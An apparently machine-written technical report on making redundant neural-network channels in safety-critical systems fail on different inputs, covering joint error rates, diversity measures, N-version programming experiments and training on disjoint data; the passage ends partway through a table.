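# Techniques for making redundant neural networks fail on different inputs

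## Redundant network channels and how their coincident errors are measured

A redundant system has more than one component for the same job, so it can still do the job when one fails. Engineers have long built hardware this way. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote determines the output. *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) applies the idea to neural networks and tests it on diagnosing faults in a diesel engine.

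A second copy of the same network adds nothing, because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input, as Machida points out in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*. The networks should differ so that where one errs, another is right. Developers try to achieve this with separate teams, separate training data, different architectures, extra terms in the training objective or different sensors. Comparing these methods requires a way to count the errors that networks share.

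### Why a train would carry two obstacle detectors

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assessed the risk of software that uses camera images to detect obstacles on the track ahead of a freight train with nobody on board. The hazard they consider is a miss, where there is an obstacle but the software signals a clear track. A false alarm makes the train brake unnecessarily, which causes a delay but endangers few people. They set the maximum for a freight train at 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, or one in ten million hours. From published results, they conclude that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing gets the probability of a wrong classification below 0.02, and their worked example uses 0.04. If an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, as they assume, a single detector misses something about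 every 300 hours, which is more than thirty thousand times the maximum rate.

So they put in two channels. A channel is one complete network, with its input, that does the task without help from the others. On this train each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and no link connects the two. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so the system misses only what both miss. (Gleirscher and colleagues would rather build one of the two from conventional image processing, with two differently trained networks as the alternative.)

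If the two channels err independently, the chance that both miss is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. At two events a day, one pair has a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is still too high. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, but its stated factors multiply to the larger figure.) The paper then combines three such pairs, again assuming independence, and gets 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the limit.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. Fog can violate this assumption because it blinds both cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues handle fog separately, by having the sensors detect that their images have lost all structure and stopping the train. For everything else, they propose a statistical test of whether the two channels base their decisions on the same pixels, with retraining if they do. This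 test doesn't directly measure whether the channels fail independently, since two channels could rely on quite different pixels and still both miss a grey object on grey ballast.

Cars and aircraft use similar layouts. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a driving system with several AI models, each producing its own list of objects, and a separate fallback path that uses no AI. In BMW's Personal Pilot L3, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the software computes safety constraints on individual sensor channels and switches to a safe fallback trajectory when the car violates two or more of them. The same paper notes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers claim a lower integrity level for redundant parts only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself, which the definition of a channel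 also requires.

In aviation, the reason for adding a second network can be certification. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) started from a single network that reads airport signs and met Design Assurance Level D, the lowest of the levels they consider. To reach the stricter Level C, they added a second, dissimilar network and a monitor that blocks the output whenever the two disagree about the sign or its position. An error still gets through if both networks report the same wrong sign in the same place.

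### The joint error rate

A channel's individual error rate is the share of inputs on which it is wrong, and the joint error rate is the share on which all the channels are wrong. For the train, the inputs are images that contain an obstacle, and "wrong" means missing it. The error correlation ρ, which relates the two rates, is the Pearson correlation between the channels' error indicators, which equal 1 where a channel is wrong and 0 where it is right.

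The connection takes only a few lines to derive. Let X be the error indicator of channel A and Y that of channel B, and suppose that both channels have individual error rate p. The average of X is then p, and so is the average of Y. The product XY equals 1 only where both channels are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate, J. The covariance of X and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, J − p². An indicator with average p has variance p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which multiply to p(1 − p), gives

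ρ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and therefore

J = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The term p² is what independence would give, and the rest is the price of correlation. (With unequal error rates the first term becomes the product of the two rates, and the product of the two standard deviations takes the place of p(1 − p).) For two channels that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the formula gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Joint error rate | Gain over one channel |
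|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | about 0.0002 | about 50-fold |
| 0.24 | about 0.0025 | about 4-fold |
| 0.58 | about 0.0058 | about 1.7-fold |

The last two correlations come from experiments. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found a correlation of 0.58 between two small networks that read handwritten letters, even though the two had different architectures, training data and starting weights. The 0.24 is the average among five networks that each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. These networks misread roughly 10% of the letters and 18 to 30% of the digits, so applying their correlations to channels with a 1% error rate is an illustration, not a forecast.

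Improving the individual channels does not remove the limit that correlated errors place on redundancy. The gain over one channel is 1/(p + ρ(1 − p)). Under independence this is 1/p, which grows without limit as the channels improve. With any positive correlation, the gain cannot exceed 1/ρ however small p becomes, so a ρ of 0.24 caps it at about fourfold. In the train example, with an error rate of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.24, both channels miss on about 0.011 of the occasions that matter, nearly seven times the 0.0016 expected under independence.

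Only a small part of the correlation scale is useful here. Two channels that each have a 1% error rate and never err together have a correlation of about −0.01, so the whole range from that ideal to independence lies between −0.01 and 0. A correlation of +0.01, which most fields would treat as negligible, doubles the joint error rate expected under independence. Real networks have correlations far above zero because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the next. The difficulty function describes this by giving, for each input, the probability that a version built by a given method fails on it.

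With three or more channels, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the channels are wrong together. Suppose three channels each have a 1% error rate and every pair has zero correlation. If the channels are fully independent, all three are wrong on one input in a million. But zero pairwise correlation also allows the third channel to be wrong whenever any two are, and then all three are wrong on one input in ten thousand. Many studies of larger groups report an average of pairwise correlations, which can therefore hide a hundredfold difference in the joint error rate.

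### Other measures, computed from one table

Studies report shared errors in several ways, and the figures do not convert into one another at sight. A made-up example helps. Two channels look at the same 1,000 images, each with an obstacle in it:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 930 | 30 | 960 |
| A wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The individual error rates are 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B. The joint error rate is 20/1,000 = 0.02, ten times the 0.002 that independence would give. Engineers sometimes set an upper limit on this factor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls two sub-systems "one side c-approximate independent" if their joint error rate is at most c times the product of their individual rates. The pair in the table meets this definition only if c is at least 10.

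Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, collected ten statistics of this kind, including "double fault", which is the joint error rate. Their correlation coefficient, ρ, multiplies the two cells where the channels match, subtracts the product of the two cells where they differ, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here that is (930 × 20 − 20 × 30)/√(960 × 40 × 950 × 50), or about 0.42. The Q statistic divides the same numerator, 18,000, by the sum of the two products, 19,200, which gives 0.94. Both statistics equal 0 under independence and have the same sign, but Q is always at least as large in magnitude. The same pair of channels can therefore look almost totally dependent by Q and only moderately dependent by ρ.

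The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which exactly one channel is right, here (30 + 20)/1,000 = 0.05. It equals the sum of the two individual error rates minus twice the joint error rate, so it can rise for a good reason (fewer shared errors) or a bad one (more errors altogether).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures whether networks and people make the same mistakes. It corrects for chance agreement, because two accurate observers agree on most inputs simply by both being right. Two independent channels, each with a 1% error rate, agree on 98% of inputs. The paper's measure, error consistency (also known as Cohen's kappa), is the observed overlap in excess of chance, divided by the largest excess possible. In the table, the channels are both right or both wrong on 950 images, an observed overlap of 0.95. Chance would give 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 =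 0.914, so error consistency is (0.95 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. This is close to ρ because the channels have similar error rates, and the two measures are equal when the error rates are equal.

The most direct measure for an engineer may be the chance that B fails given that A has failed. In the table this is 20/40 = 0.5, compared with 0.05 if the channels failed independently. Machida defines a closely related measure, overlap, as the number of shared errors divided by the smaller of the two error counts. The two measures are equal when A makes fewer errors than B. The failure rate of the pair is then the overlap times A's error rate, 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so adding channel B removes half of A's misses.

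### When a lower correlation is worse

Most of these measures stay the same if every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. Kuncheva and Whitaker mark the Q statistic, the correlation and the disagreement rate as symmetric in this sense. Swapping the 930 and the 20 in the table, so that both channels miss the same 930 obstacles, leaves all three unchanged. Only the double fault measure reflects the increase in shared misses.

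A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. The pair above, with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.58, has a joint error rate of 0.0058. If a training method cut the correlation to 0.24 but let each channel's error rate rise to 5%, the joint rate would be 0.05² + 0.24 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.014. The joint rate would more than double even though the correlation had more than halved. At a correlation of 0.24, the method reduces the joint rate only if the individual error rates stay below about 2.3%.

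Gottschalk and colleagues found that penalizing shared errors can lower the correlation between networks but raise their joint error rate, the share of test letters that every network gets wrong. They trained groups of five networks on handwritten letters, varied the weight of the penalty, and averaged the results over 30 runs. With the weight at zero, the mean correlation was 0.70 and the joint error rate was about 4%. With the weight at 100, the correlation fell to 0.43, but the joint error rate rose to about 7% because four of the networks became much less accurate. Their accuracy dropped from about 92% to between 39% and 73%, while the fifth network stayed at 91%. A weight of 10 helped slightly, with a correlation of 0.53 and a joint error rate of about 3%.

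The joint error rate is therefore the measure for judging every technique in this report. Correlation and related measures help explain why the joint rate changed, but a study that reports only a drop in correlation does not show whether the channels became safer.

### A better answer, or fewer shared misses

Much of the research on diverse networks aims to make ensembles more accurate. An ensemble is a set of networks whose outputs are merged into one, usually by averaging. For safety, the aim is to reduce the number of inputs on which every channel is wrong. The two aims overlap, but a technique can advance one without advancing the other.

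Gottschalk and colleagues trained five letter-reading networks separately and summed their output probabilities. The merged answer was right on 92% of the letters, while at least one of the five networks was right on 96%. On the three-dimensional digits the figures were 89% and 97%, so for about 8% of inputs at least one network was right but the merged answer was wrong.

Results about ensembles therefore need careful interpretation. Kuncheva and Whitaker questioned whether diversity measures help build more accurate ensembles in real problems. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, formed all 364 possible trios from 14 image classifiers and compared each trio with its own best member. The more the members disagreed, the less averaging their answers improved on the best member. With majority voting,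 most trios did worse than their best member. This is good evidence against choosing ensemble members by how much they disagree, but it does not show that the trios shared many errors. A weak network can make the vote less accurate while still being right on some inputs that the other two get wrong.

Sharkey and Sharkey's scale of diversity has four levels. At the top level, no two networks in the set fail on the same test input. At the second, some failures coincide, but the majority is always right. At the third, the majority sometimes fails, but at least one network is right on every input. At the fourth, some inputs make every network fail. An ensemble that works by majority vote needs one of the top two levels, but the third is enough for an obstacle detector that brakes on any single alarm.

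That detector raises more false alarms than a single channel does. If two channels each raise one on 1% of clear images, independently of each other, the train brakes on about 2% of them. Gottschalk and colleagues raise the same worry about pedestrian detection, and rules that require k out of n channels to agree are the usual way of trading misses against false alarms. Tasks with many possible answers are harder still, because when two channels read a runway sign differently, the system cannot determine from their answers alone which one is right. Any rule that picks one of the channels' answers then has an error rate no lower than the joint error rate.

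Sharkey and Sharkey also stress that a set of networks has its diversity level only for a particular test set. If two channels never err together on 1,000 test images, their joint error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.003. That is thirty times the rate for two independent channels that each have a 1% error rate.

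## Separate development teams, and why their versions still fail together

The oldest way to make two channels differ is to have two teams build them without contact, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Railway and aircraft engineers already relied on this method for ordinary software in the 1980s, when two computer scientists tested whether versions built this way fail independently.

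### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric (for example, whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew why they had to work separately and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

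The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each one on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimate that a million such events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

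The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, and on two of those, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 inputs would be expected to make more than one fail. That figure is derived from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report, z = 100.5, which means the observed count was about a hundred standard deviations above the expected one.

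Having students from the same university, with the same teachers, does not account for these shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and on every one of those inputs a particular Irvine program failed too. A system with those two programs as its channels would have been as unreliable as the Virginia program alone. Adding up the counts in the paper's tables, the average pair of programs from different universities failed together on about 11 inputs per million, and the average pair from the same university on about 15. If the programs failed independently, both figures would be about 0.4. Pairs from different universities therefore had perhaps a quarter fewer shared failures, and even that difference is uncertain because a few programs dominate both averages.

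The shared faults mostly came from gaps in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. These comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the task required. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two angles (0° and 180°) at which they do. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

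The extra versions still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average pair failed together on about 13, a 54-fold improvement. Independent failures would have given a nearly 2,000-fold improvement. In the formula for the joint error rate, an error correlation of only about 0.02 accounts for the difference. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that majority votes among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but that some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

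### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming in the 1970s, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming, because the students had worked alone on a class project with no prescribed development method, 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software, and a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. In their own experiment at UCLA, he and his colleagues removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

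Knight and Leveson responded to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that the programmers had tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened programs for the experiment. Their specification was short because it contained no algorithms, whereas the 64-page specification used at UCLA prescribed many, leaving programmers less freedom to differ. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson acknowledge that its 100 test inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

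Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults. A low count does not show that failures rarely coincide, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults. Knight and Leveson also found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They could also cite a replication in which a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, obtained 20 programs from four universities by a method close to UCLA's, ran them on 921,000 inputs, and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

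The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, mainly because of the NASA result. The critics' broader conjecture, that a stricter process reduces coincident failures, remained untested because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. All of these experiments also used students and small programs. There is a hint that experience would not have helped much, since one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming had failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence fails for their particular problem.

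### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Littlewood and colleagues describe it in terms of all the programs that a given development method could produce, each with some probability of being the one a team writes. Building a version is then a random draw from this population, and two teams that never communicate draw independently. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

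For a fixed input x, the two versions really are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². But the inputs themselves vary, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all the inputs that the system meets. Independence over all inputs would require the square of the average instead. The gap between an average of squares and the square of an average is the variance, so

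E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, versions from separate teams fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the teams had no contact. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

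If two inputs are equally likely and their difficulty θ is 0 and 0.02, each version fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two versions fail together at a rate of half of 0.02², or 0.0002, which is twice the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently. A review by Littlewood and colleagues gives an example with five inputs, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The difficulty of the other four ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single version then fails with probability 0.0058, and both versions in a pair fail with probability 0.0037. Adding the second version removes little more than a third of the failures, and the joint rate is 110 times what it would be under independence.

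The joint error rate therefore depends on how concentrated the errors are. Suppose that all errors fall on a fraction h of the inputs, and that these inputs are equally difficult. If each version has an overall error rate p, its error rate on those inputs is p/h, and the joint error rate is h × (p/h)² = p²/h. For p = 0.01, errors concentrated in a tenth of the inputs give a joint rate of 0.001, ten times the rate for independent errors. If they are concentrated in 2% of the inputs, the joint rate is 0.005, and the second channel only halves the error rate. Most tasks that engineers give to neural networks have a small share of hard inputs, such as dark, blurred or unusual images, so errors are usually concentrated in this way.

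The model describes only the average over all pairs of versions that a method could produce, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. It also provides no way to predict the joint failure rate of a new system, because estimating θ(x) for even one input would take many separately built versions. Under the model, a developer cannot assume that two versions with failure rates of 10⁻³ make a system with a rate of 10⁻⁶, and has to measure the pair.

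### Teams that use different methods

Four years later, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own population of possible programs, and so its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, both fail on input x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and the average over inputs is

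E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the two-input example, method A has difficulties of 0 and 0.02. If method B has the reverse, each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but no input is hard for both, so the joint failure rate is 0.

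Real cases of negative covariance are scarce. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from the Knight and Leveson experiment's data. They found a negative covariance in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but a later review calls that experiment rather contrived and finds no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

Mixing methods has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding it shows that the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never above the average of the joint failure rates of an AA pair and a BB pair. If a manager does not know which method is better, using both is therefore, on average, at least as good as using one of them twice.

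The advantage of mixing methods can disappear if one method is known to be better. Let A again have difficulties of 0 and 0.02, and let B have 0.05 and 0.03. The inputs that are harder for one method are easier for the other, so the covariance is negative. But two A versions fail together at a rate of 0.0002, while an A version and a B version do so at 0.0003, because B is a worse method. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this can happen, and also that two mediocre but very different methods can together beat two versions from the best method available.

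The guarantee for mixed pairs also applies only when one correct version is enough, as in the obstacle detector that brakes on any alarm. For a majority vote among three versions, Littlewood and colleagues report that one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than one method used three times, even when all three have the same average failure rate.

### Programs written by coding agents

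Experiments with human teams are expensive, which is one reason the early ones had so few versions. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, have made versions cheap to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, 23 language models in five agent systems, and three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

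On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 21 programs that did fail, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system and 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the system made little difference. Most of the shared failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, both of which depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like the misunderstandings of geometry that Knight and Leveson found in students.

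Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. Much of this threefold gain comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for trios. Voting can correct an error that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

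In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of problems. They had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. The remaining programs passed every test for their problem 88% of the time. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, achieving 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from a single model, and the style of prompt made almost no difference.

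The single-model groups were nevertheless right more often than the mixed ones (94% against 91% with five programs), probably because the most accurate models supplied most of the programs that passed the screening. This is the trade-off between quality and difference in the Littlewood–Miller model, and here quality mattered more. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

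### Networks from different developers

When the versions are themselves neural networks, the development method includes the training data and the training procedure as well as the code. The nearest thing to separate teams is a set of networks from different companies and laboratories. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and grouped them into eight families by architecture. Every model answered the same questions from three benchmarks, and for each pair he calculated the correlation between their scores on each question. (Some questions allow partial credit, so this is close to the error correlation defined earlier but not identical.)

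| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about images) | 20,001 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.86 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.59 |
| GQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) | 12,578 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.49 |

The errors of models from different families were only slightly less correlated. Under the 1/ρ cap, a correlation of 0.67 limits the gain from a second channel to about 1.5-fold, and a correlation of 0.53 limits it to about 1.9-fold. On VQAv2, all 17 models were wrong on the same 1.1% of questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on less than one in a billion questions.

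The effective number of voters comes from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation the models share. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which equals 17 for 17 uncorrelated models and 1 for 17 identical ones. The result of about three depends on this formula. A simpler one, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which Bugaud also uses for models within a family, gives fewer than two effective voters on VQAv2 when r is the average correlation over all pairs.

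Two of the eight families, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, come from the same developer, which raises the correlation across families and probably makes these figures understate the difference between separate developers and a single one. Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. Ten of the fifteen pairs within families are pairs of Qwen2.5-VL models, several of them the same 7-billion-parameter model with different additional training, so the 0.67 partly reflects near-copies. Bugaud's families also differ in both architecture and developer, so the study cannot show which of the two lowered the correlation.

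Text-only models follow a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate. The measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it cannot be turned into a joint error rate. It does capture whether a second model would expose the first one's mistake, because comparing their answers reveals no error when both choose the same wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a finer measure that also accounts for agreement on right answers and the probabilities models assign to each option, and applies it to language models that judge each other's answers.

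If errors become more alike as models improve, redundancy will lose value as the individual channels get better. The evidence for this is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest code-writing models had more distinctive failures than the weak ones. The overlap in failures was 0.8 standard deviations above chance for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.4 for a pair of weak models. They measured whether models failed the same test, whereas the evidence that errors become more alike comes from models choosing the same wrong option. Accurate models may agree on a wrong option simply because it is the most plausible one.

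### What separate teams still have in common

Separate teams are a good defence against slips. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, for example, only one program had a function that never set its result on one path. For a neural network, the counterparts are an error in the code that prepares the images, an unlucky random initialization or a badly chosen training setting. Another team is unlikely to repeat these, and if it does, they will probably affect different inputs.

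Errors that come from a shared specification are harder to avoid. If the specification leaves out a case, all the teams may leave it out. Two of the launch conditions were unclear about how to calculate an angle, and some of the coding agents' programs failed as a result. Separating the teams can even make such errors more likely to go unnoticed. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

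For a neural network, the labelling rules are part of the specification. Suppose two companies train obstacle detectors for the freight train of the previous section, and both follow an industry guide that tells annotators not to mark plastic sheeting as an obstacle. Both networks learn to ignore it. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the difficulty of images of sheeting is close to 1 for every team. If they make up 0.1% of the images that matter, the joint error rate cannot fall much below 0.001, which is ten times the rate for two independent channels with 1% error rates. Adding more teams that follow the guide would not lower that floor. Tests on images labelled under the same guide would not reveal the problem, because both networks' outputs would match the labels.

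A shared benchmark can make networks fail on the same inputs in a subtler way. When several teams choose among their candidate networks by the score on one public test set, they all reduce the errors that the set reveals and have little reason to reduce the others. The remaining errors then concentrate in the kinds of input that the benchmark lacks, which is when p²/h is large. For a related reason, Knight and Leveson gave every program different acceptance tests, and doing the same with networks would take little effort. Separate companies also often use the same public training images and pretrained networks. A project that controls its own training can at least decide which channel learns from which images, although all the images may still be labelled using the same guide.

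## Training the channels on disjoint data

A developer can divide the training images into two parts and train one channel on each, so a wrongly labelled image misleads only one channel. However, each channel then learns from half the images and errs more often. Two networks trained on the same images do not end up identical, so whether splitting the data is worthwhile depends on how many errors they would share without the split.

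### Two networks that differ only by chance

A network's weights start at random values, and the training program presents the images in small batches, in random order. Programmers control both with a number called the random seed. Changing the starting weights or the order generally produces a different trained network, as *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks with different starting weights differ more from each other than variants sampled around a single trained network do.

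Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured the difference by training pairs of image classifiers on three collections of small images and counting how often the two gave different answers to the same test image. If each network has error rate p, the disagreement rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 2p. When the networks shared their training data and differed only in starting weights, or only in the order of the images, the disagreement rate was typically between about 0.77p and p.

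This gives a lower bound on the joint error rate J. Exactly one of the two networks is right on a fraction 2(p − J) of the images, and they disagree on all of these, so the disagreement rate is at least 2(p − J). J is therefore at least p minus half the disagreement rate, a bound between 0.5p and 0.62p. A second network with a new seed corrects at most half of the first one's errors, and may correct far fewer.

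Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. Suppose a developer trains many such networks, and a share q of them votes "dog" on some image. The votes are calibrated if images with that vote share show a dog with probability q. Then a randomly chosen network agrees with the true label as often as it agrees with another randomly chosen network, so the error rate equals the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues prove this equality for calibrated votes but do not explain why training produces calibrated votes.

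Varying the random seed gives a limited benefit. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce diverse models unless the developer intervenes, and training on separate data is one of the simplest interventions.

### Missing images and misleading images

A random split gives both channels the same kinds of image in about the same proportions, while a split by source gives each channel the images from one place, period, vehicle fleet or labelling team.

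Randomly splitting the training data can remove the correlation between two channels' errors without making the pair safer. Suppose that the inputs fall into many rare types, and that a network handles a type correctly only if its training set contains at least one image of it. Each type has a 1% chance of being absent from the whole pool. Two channels trained on the whole pool then fail on the same 1% of inputs, and their error correlation is 1. After a random split, the two halves lack a given type independently, each with probability 0.1, so both lack it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each channel now errs on 10% of inputs and the correlation is 0, but the joint error rate is still 1%, because both channels fail exactly when the pool has no image of the type.

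Splitting the data reduces shared errors caused by isolated labelling mistakes. Suppose instead that a network errs on a type if its training set contains a wrongly labelled image of it, and that the pool contains such an image for 1% of types. Two channels trained on the whole pool again share all their errors. After a random split, each channel errs on about 0.5% of inputs, and both err on only about 0.0025%, where each half has its own mislabelled image. Splitting does not help with faults in a shared labelling guide.

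Real networks need more than one example of a type and tolerate some bad labels, so the balance between these two effects has to be measured in experiments. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identical classifiers on random disjoint subsets of the same data. The two agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the true label. Two classifiers that are each right on half the images of a ten-class problem would therefore agree on about half the images, compared with about 28% if they erred independently and picked wrong answers at random.

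Networks trained on disjoint data disagree only slightly more than networks that differ only in their random seeds. Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs on disjoint halves of the training set. These pairs typically disagreed on between p and 1.11p of the images, which lowers the floor under the joint error rate to between 0.44p and 0.5p. But p is now the error rate of a network trained on half the data, which is normally higher, so a lower floor relative to p need not mean a lower joint error rate.

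### An experiment with eight combinations

Gottschalk and colleagues compared training on disjoint data with other ways of making two networks differ. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on EMNIST (handwritten letters, 60,000 for training) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs in ten categories, 37,500 for training after they set a quarter aside for validation). The two networks could have the same or different training data, architectures and initialisers, giving eight combinations. For different data, each network got one of "two disjoint chunks" of the training and validation images, but they do not state whether they drew the chunks at random. The second architecture had one extra layer, and the initialisers drew starting weights from either a uniform or a normal distribution. The figures are averages over ten runs.

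| Data | Architecture | Initialiser | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 0.71 | 91.17% | 0.73 | 72.27% |
| Same | Same | Different | 0.71 | 91.17% | 0.74 | 72.19% |
| Same | Different | Same | 0.71 | 91.13% | 0.74 | 72.08% |
| Same | Different | Different | 0.71 | 91.13% | 0.74 | 72.14% |
| Different | Same | Same | 0.58 | 89.65% | 0.66 | 66.10% |
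| Different | Same | Different | 0.58 | 89.76% | 0.65 | 66.08% |
| Different | Different | Same | 0.57 | 89.74% | 0.66 | 66.29% |
| Different | Different | Different | 0.58 | 89.62% | 0.65 | 66.30% |

Only changing the training data substantially affected the correlation. Changing the architecture or the initialiser moved it by at most 0.01, although adding one layer is a weak test of architecture. Statistical tests rejected independence in all eight cases.

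The results for these eight pairs include the correlation and the average accuracy but not the joint error rate. The two-channel formula, J = p² + ρp(1 − p), gives an estimate if both networks in a pair have the same error rate. Averaging the four rows with shared data and the four with disjoint data gives:

| Dataset | Data | Individual error rate | ρ | Estimated joint error rate | Multiple of the rate under independence |
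|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Same | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 8.3 |
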